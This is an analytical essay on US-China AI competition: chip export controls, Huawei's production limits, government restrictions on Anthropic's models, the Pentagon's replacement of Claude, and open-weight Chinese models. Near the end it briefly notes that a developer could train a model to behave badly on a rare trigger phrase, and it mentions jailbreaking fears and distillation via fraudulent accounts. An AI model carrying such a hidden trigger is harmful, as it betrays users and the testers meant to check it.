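Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

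A lack of chips seems to limit China's AI compute more than a lack of buildings or power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is about 43 percent of the US capacity, but China has only about 20 percent as much AI compute by the estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The comparison is rough, because the figures are from different years and many data centres do ordinary computing.

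### Switching to Huawei

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute. Developers used Western chips to train more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Blablová and Rahman found that many developers then began using Huawei's chips to run finished models and saving their Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei's newest chip suits this arrangement. The Ascend 950DT does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but reads from memory about as fast. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the same memory speed per dollar. A customer that mostly generates text from an existing model might therefore lose little by buying from Huawei, if Huawei's less mature software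 works well enough.

Training on Chinese chips is harder but becoming more common. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Chinese chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that these chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

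Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei would add less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 880,000 H100-equivalents to Nvidia's 23 million. If China could get only Huawei's chips, adding one year of both companies' output to ChinaTalk's totals would reduce China's share of the world's computing power from 14 percent to about 8 percent.

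High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than anything else. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but word leaked in July, giving Chinese companies months to stockpile it. Epoch AI expects stockpiled and smuggled HBM to supply about 430,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026, and the stockpile to be gone after that. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM as China can make, and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, it would then produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia (1/(11 × 9)).

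This forecast assumes that Chinese memory makers improve only as fast as Epoch AI expects. Even so, the memory controls look more effective than the early chip controls, which Nvidia could satisfy by redesigning a processor. Huawei cannot easily design its chips around a memory shortage, though it has tried by giving one version of the Ascend 950 a slower kind of memory that China makes in larger quantities.

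### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

Chinese models have improved greatly since 2022, and the best open-weight ones are now only about four to eight months behind the leading closed models. This seems to show that the controls failed. But a country can be very short of compute and still have enough for one good model. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Horinger's chips achieved 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the site could do that many in

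10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 81,000 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 36 days

Huawei's software would probably achieve less than 40 percent, so the real run might take two or three months. Either way, a data centre with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity is large enough for the run. But a Chinese developer would lack the compute to run thousands of experiments beforehand and serve millions of customers afterwards.

The controls were also weak for much of the period. DeepSeek trained V3, its best-known early success, on H800 chips, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023 and keep using afterward.

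Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Chinese developers have much less money than American ones and would probably have bought fewer chips anyway, so the controls do not explain the whole gap between them. But Chinese companies bought 1.5 million deliberately weakened H20s in 18 months, smuggled better chips at some risk and rented more than a million H100-equivalents overseas, which strongly suggests that the controls left them short of chips.

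Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with its plans told The Business Times. This forecast suggests that Chinese developers can use rented overseas chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk had argued that they probably could not, because of the delay in sending data so far, but this was unconvincing because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another.

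Doubling the time between models would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a model is *L* months behind on its release and the next one arrives *T* months later, the average lag is

*L* + *T*/2

If *L* is four months, the average is seven months when Moonshot releases a model every six months and ten months when it releases one a year. Having less compute for experiments might also increase *L*.

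Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The new chip rule had only just taken effect, so it cannot have caused the delay. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American developers' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes both pressures. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any slowdown in 2027 is due to the chip rule.

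Shortages have also made Chinese developers use chips more efficiently. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that Z.ai says performs like one three or four times as large. If that is true, one effect of the controls is that Chinese developers are learning to manage with fewer chips.

### Does total compute matter more than the best model?

The researcher Lennart Heim, who co-wrote Sastry's paper, argues that people judge the controls by the wrong measure. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and said this would matter less than most people thought. Independent tests suggest that he overestimated the Chinese models, but the rest of his argument does not depend on that prediction.

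Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can match the product quality of a rival with ten, but the rival can make far more units, try out new designs and spread its fixed costs over more sales. Similarly, a country with little compute can train an excellent model but cannot support many developers, run many experiments or offer the model to the whole world.

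Heim's main example is an economy that uses AI systems as employees. The number of AI employees a country can have at any time is

*N* = *C*/*c*

where *C* is the compute available to run them and *c* is the compute each one needs. Heim says the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, and so could field ten times as many. A chart in the version published by RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a smaller advantage, with 77 percent of the world's compute in the United States and 12 percent in China, a ratio of 6.4. If Chinese models needed half as much compute for the same work, the American advantage would shrink to 3.2.

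The argument is strongest for work where running more AI gets more done, such as programming, customer service or drug research. It is weaker for tasks where a single success is enough. If only one country's model can find a certain flaw in military software, a rival with ten times the compute but a worse model may never find it. Total compute can still help, though less directly, because it can be used for research that leads to better models.

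Heim's view also makes some of the controls' failures look less serious. A smuggler who brings in 10,000 chips can help one company train a model but barely changes the national total. Letting China get the TSMC dies was a much bigger failure by this standard. Heim estimates that they gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips.

### The case for selling

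In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO, put the company's share of the Chinese market at 50 percent, down from about 90 percent before the controls. Huang long opposed the controls, saying that China was "right behind us" and that the United States had to keep exporting chips to stay ahead in AI. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026.

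Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case on strategic grounds. Sacks wanted to sell China chips that were good but not the best, so that Huawei would not have the Chinese market to itself and use the profits to compete abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, likewise said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

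The argument is that dependence on a country's chips reinforces itself. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, so their popular open-weight models run best on Nvidia's chips in other countries too. If those developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software, and the Chinese models that companies in Brazil or Indonesia download may also run well on Chinese hardware. US chipmakers would then lose customers in countries the controls were never meant to restrict.

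This is a serious long-term worry, but it does not fit present conditions very well. Huawei cannot make enough chips for China because it lacks memory, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei. AI is also making it easier to move software between chips, which weakens the dependence that Sacks hoped to create. The Chinese government also opposes that dependence. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

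According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has. The paper also says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This probably exaggerates Huawei's weakness, since Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei by Epoch AI's figures, but the point about the H200 does not depend on it.

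Renting chips to China gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because an American or allied owner can switch off a rented chip the next day. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and Moonshot's fears show how much they matter. Officials could preserve this dependence by granting short-term licences under the November rule. If they refuse nearly all licences, China will lose compute, but the United States will lose most of this leverage.

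### China's minerals

China has responded with its own export controls on materials that other countries buy mostly from Chinese refiners. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and of germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American customers.

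Gallium and germanium prices rose sharply outside China, but chip production did not stop. American companies had stockpiles, needed only small amounts and could buy some through other countries. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both metals would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its output.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, disk drives and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week.

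In a June deal, China agreed to speed up licences and the United States lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to Chinese companies. The H20 decision followed in July. SemiAnalysis reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales so that China would resume shipments of these materials. Huang's lobbying may also have influenced the decision, and a politician has reason to describe a concession to a large company as part of a bargain with China. But if Lutnick was right, the United States had to give up one of its chip restrictions to get back materials it had been able to buy in March.

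In October 2025 China went further and copied the American practice of controlling products made in other countries. It planned to require licences for some of them if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year, along with its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies.

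Rare-earth controls work faster than chip controls because a car factory uses up its magnets within weeks, while a data centre can use its chips for years. But new sources of rare earths are easier to develop than new sources of advanced chips. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee prevents Chinese producers from driving the company out of business by cutting their prices, as they did to earlier competitors.

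## What power comes from withholding models or giving them away?

The United States can restrict models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models on the market, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Chip controls work slowly against a country that already has plenty of chips, but Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day the order arrived.

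The speed of the shutdown supports the view that models give more leverage than chips. Noah Smith gives another reason in Noahpinion, which is that a country with much better models might be able to hack anyone who relied on weaker ones for defence. If China used such a lead to erase the savings in American bank accounts, the United States would hardly respond with nuclear weapons, and it could not hack through China's better defences. Smith accepts that AI could instead make hacking less important by helping defenders fix flaws first. He leaves out the sanctions, chip controls and conventional force that the United States could use in return. Still, his argument shows that a withheld model gives its owner power only if it provides an important ability that others cannot get elsewhere.

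### Access for selected customers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix the flaws before anyone else had a similar model.

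Anthropic formed a group called Project Glasswing and is funding the members' access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations. All eight named members are American.

This head start can help defenders considerably, even if it lasts only a few months. Suppose the members could find 1,000 serious flaws and fixed half of those remaining each month. If a rival got a similar model after four months, only about 60 flaws would be left (1,000 ÷ 2⁴). But the fixes protect only people who install them, and an attacker can study a published fix to learn what flaw it corrects.

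Anthropic later released Fable for general use. It has the same underlying abilities as Mythos but stronger safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register to use their models that are best at hacking.

Anthropic also turns away customers because of who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that are more than half owned by organisations in China or other countries where Anthropic does not sell, even if they operate elsewhere. Such a rule seems hard to enforce, since Anthropic says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

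Nobody outside Anthropic can get its newest models. The company has stated that it has internal models better than Mythos, as Smith notes. It can use them for its own research, but they bring in no customer revenue while it withholds them.

### What the June ban achieved

The government feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable, that is, get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the ban denied foreigners very little that they could not get from another company.

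On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic promised to let federal officials test new frontier models before release, which was a smaller concession than it sounds because the company had already worked with the government on tests of Fable.

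The government therefore got something from an American company. The government gave security as its reason for the ban and did not present the ban as a way to bargain with other countries, so the episode shows how fast customers can lose access to a model but not what a foreign customer would concede to get it back.

Customers also had substitutes. The ban did not cover Anthropic's other models, and the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 a day later. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that on a test of producing business documents, Fable 5 scored 1,587, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, Fable would beat Opus about 79 percent of the time and GLM-5.2 about 86 percent. So a foreign company lost a clearly better model, but the free GLM-5.2 was not much worse than Opus, the best model Anthropic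 could still sell it.

### How long did Mythos stay ahead?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that its score of 84.5 percent on the security test CyberGym, slightly above that of Mythos 5, also beat the 83.6 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The length of Anthropic's lead on this test depends on when one starts counting:

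| Starting point in 2026 | Time until GLM-5.3's announcement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes training the original Mythos, January | About seven months |
| Anthropic begins using it internally, February | About six months |
| Selected partners get Mythos Preview, 7 April | Just over four months |
| The government suspends Mythos 5, already in use, 12 June | Nine weeks |

Z.ai held back the weights for another two weeks, so other people could not run the model themselves until the end of August.

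CyberGym leaves out much of what made Mythos worrying. The test gives a model a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and the model has to write an input that triggers the flaw. As noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, this is different from finding a flaw. The paper that introduced CyberGym also describes a search for new flaws, in which AI produced 759 crashes. When people checked them, they confirmed only nine zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. A good hacker therefore also has to recognise which crashes matter.

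CyberGym also doesn't require a working attack, and Mythos 5 was still well ahead at building one. In a timed test of this skill, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks in two hours and 247 in six. GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and 130 in six, which is fewer than Mythos 5 completed in two.

Counting from the preview, Anthropic therefore had the exclusive ability to trigger known flaws for about four months, and to build attacks for longer. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking is consistent with this.

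Z.ai does not seem to have planned to catch up so fast. Its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its scores on tests of building attacks. A government that counts on keeping such an ability exclusive may get little warning before it spreads.

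### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

A customer also depends more on a model the longer it would take to switch. In 2026 the Pentagon had to find out how long it would take to replace Claude. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

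Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude created a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

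The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). By June the transition was about two thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge, said it was about 90 percent complete and that he expected it to finish that month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

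The Pentagon needed six to seven months to replace a supplier it had relied on for classified work. Someone close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Most of the time went to reconnecting other software, getting security approvals and retraining people. They needed retraining because they had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check, and a new model makes different mistakes.

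The Pentagon's experience may not apply to other customers. Its approval process is notoriously slow, and a former official said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months, so a business could probably switch chatbots much faster. But the Pentagon also used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, so it had less to rebuild than a company whose agents carry out whole jobs. Such a company might need just as long as the Pentagon did to replace its agents.

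It is harder to establish whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had led the negotiations that broke down. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed this more on the systems, which did not allow agents or access to email, than on the models.

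#### Why refusing brought Anthropic so little

Anthropic had rivals, so it could not use Claude to win its terms. Within hours of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. Generals and investors also began calling smaller AI companies (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

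Its position did have some effect, since OpenAI hastily added limits on surveillance to its own deal after staff and the public objected. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon might have had to accept them. But it could also have tried to compel the developers. Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order companies to supply what national defence needs.

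Anthropic challenged the designation under two separate laws, with opposite results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge argued that the law on supply-chain risks does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

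The courts' disagreement matters for Anthropic's leverage. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models already running on national security systems. If that is right, Anthropic could refuse to supply updates but could not switch off those copies the way it had switched off Fable for ordinary customers.

Lin also noted that the government kept discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic after calling the company a risk. Officials could replace the older Claude models within months, but they still wanted Mythos, which was the hardest to match. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were all available on the Pentagon's general AI portal by the end of August. With these alternatives in place, the next supplier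 to refuse will have even less leverage.

### Abilities that nobody sells

Some abilities matter most when their owner does not sell them. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, wanted a small team working with it to do any further research.

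The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause, but they had already restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

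A way to break a widely used code is nearly useless as an open threat, because anyone who heard the threat would change codes. It is also hard to sell without losing the secret. But a government that kept the method secret could read its rivals' messages, or replace its own codes before anyone else found the weakness. The government would gain an advantage without any market power or leverage in negotiations.

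A weakness in encryption may be even harder to keep secret than a model. Finding it can take a great deal of computing, but the explanation may fit in a short paper. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Her point about secrecy is convincing, because rivals have quickly matched other abilities. Even so, a few months' warning could be valuable, because replacing codes takes a long time and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

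### What China gains from free models

Chinese developers have mostly taken the opposite approach and published their weights. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese models had more total downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers had built more new models from Chinese ones. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets, so free models may bring them some paying customers.

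Publishing weights also helps a country that is short of chips. A developer that sells access to its model needs enough chips to serve every customer, but customers can run a published model on their own chips. A company in Brazil can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips that China could not legally buy. Moonshot and Z.ai can therefore reach far more people than they could serve themselves.

In return, Chinese developers give up most of the revenue from their models. Chan notes that American companies earn far more money directly from theirs. China also gives up the power to withdraw a published model. Beijing could not withdraw GLM-5.2 from the whole world in an evening, as the United States could with Fable.

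That weakness makes Chinese models more attractive to customers who fear being cut off. The June ban gave foreign companies a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off, and Z.ai had one ready the next day. China gains users and goodwill this way but not leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold models it has already given away.

### Does a downloaded model create dependence?

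In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are good, cheap and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that the chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. Chan had already mentioned that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

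The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models as an alternative.

Whether these companies depend on China is a separate question from whether the models are safe. What a supplier can take away varies with how the customer gets the model:

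| How the customer gets the model | What the supplier can withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's servers | All access, within hours | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Closed model on the customer's own network | Updates and support | Claude at the Pentagon |
| Open-weight model on the developer's servers | That service, though others can run the same model | GLM-5.2 from Z.ai |
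| Downloaded open weights | Future versions | Any company running its own copy of Qwen |

A company that has downloaded Qwen depends on Alibaba only for better versions. Suppose it uses a model six months behind the frontier and Chinese developers stop publishing. A year later, its copy would be 18 months behind. But the company could turn to American open models, such as Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron, so it would lose only whatever advantage newer Chinese models would have had over these.

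The claim that removal would take years looks too pessimistic for a single company, since even the Pentagon replaced most of its Claude systems in about six months. It is more plausible for the economy as a whole, because many companies buy software without knowing which model it uses. Cursor's customers discovered this when its own model turned out to be adapted from Kimi.

Security is the better reason for concern. A developer could train a model to behave badly in response to a rare phrase that testers might never try. That could cause harm even if nobody cuts off the supply. The chairs' proposal to keep the models out of sensitive infrastructure addresses this danger directly. A shop that uses Qwen to answer questions about refunds has much less to fear.

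### A shared model for middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China could try to avoid depending on either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a group of "middle powers", including European countries, pool money and talent to build an open-weight model that would stay one or two tiers behind the frontier. They expect most of the profit to go to businesses that use AI well, and for that Europe needs cheap access to good models more than it needs to own the best one.

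They describe the project as an option that becomes valuable if the leaders ration access to their models or if one company tries to lock in the whole market. If neither happens, the countries still have a useful computing centre. Rationing has looked less remote since the ban on foreign users in June.

Some invented numbers illustrate how to value such an option. Suppose the project costs $10 billion a year, and the countries in the group spend $200 billion a year on AI services. If a lack of competition would let suppliers charge 20 percent more, the countries would lose $40 billion a year. The project is then worth its cost if the chance of that price increase without the project is above 25 percent (10 ÷ 40). Losing access completely would do more damage, so a smaller chance of that could also justify the cost.

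#### Could they afford it?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the project is probably affordable. They point out that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, less than a twentieth of the $286 billion invested in the United States, yet Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier.

However, China probably spends far more than $12.4 billion. Chan reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or almost $18 billion a year. A European project might also struggle to hire good researchers or make decisions quickly, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves note that Meta and xAI have found it hard to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

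#### Readers' objections

One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's article asked why Europe should spend heavily to join a business that the article expects to be unprofitable. Governments could instead support companies that use American models and benefit when the developers undercut one another. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the shared model to protect that competition, so it could be worthwhile even if it never made a profit. But Chinese and American open models already provide competition for free. The shared model would add much only if those releases stopped or governments banned them, and by then it would be too late to start building the team needed to develop it.

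Another objection came from a reader who co-wrote an earlier plan for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory modelled on Europe's centre for particle physics. The reader no longer supports a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier but also doubts strategies based on open models, because CAISI's tests suggest that Chinese open models are falling further behind. The reader would rather see Europe build more computing capacity. Independent estimates of the gap vary too much to show that it is steadily widening, but more capacity makes sense either way, since the group would need accelerators to run any model.

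The two plans also differ on whether to release the model's weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that published a detailed plan for the laboratory, would stop releasing them as the model became more capable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would keep them open by default. This is difficult because a model can develop dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, as GLM-5.3 did with hacking. If that happened to a public project, it would have to decide whether to publish a model that could be used in attacks its members' hospitals and banks were not ready to defend against.

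A model one or two tiers behind the leaders would most help countries that worry about the price of everyday AI. Early access to models like Mythos would better protect countries that fear an attack by someone with the best model, but they would have to negotiate that access with Anthropic and the American government.
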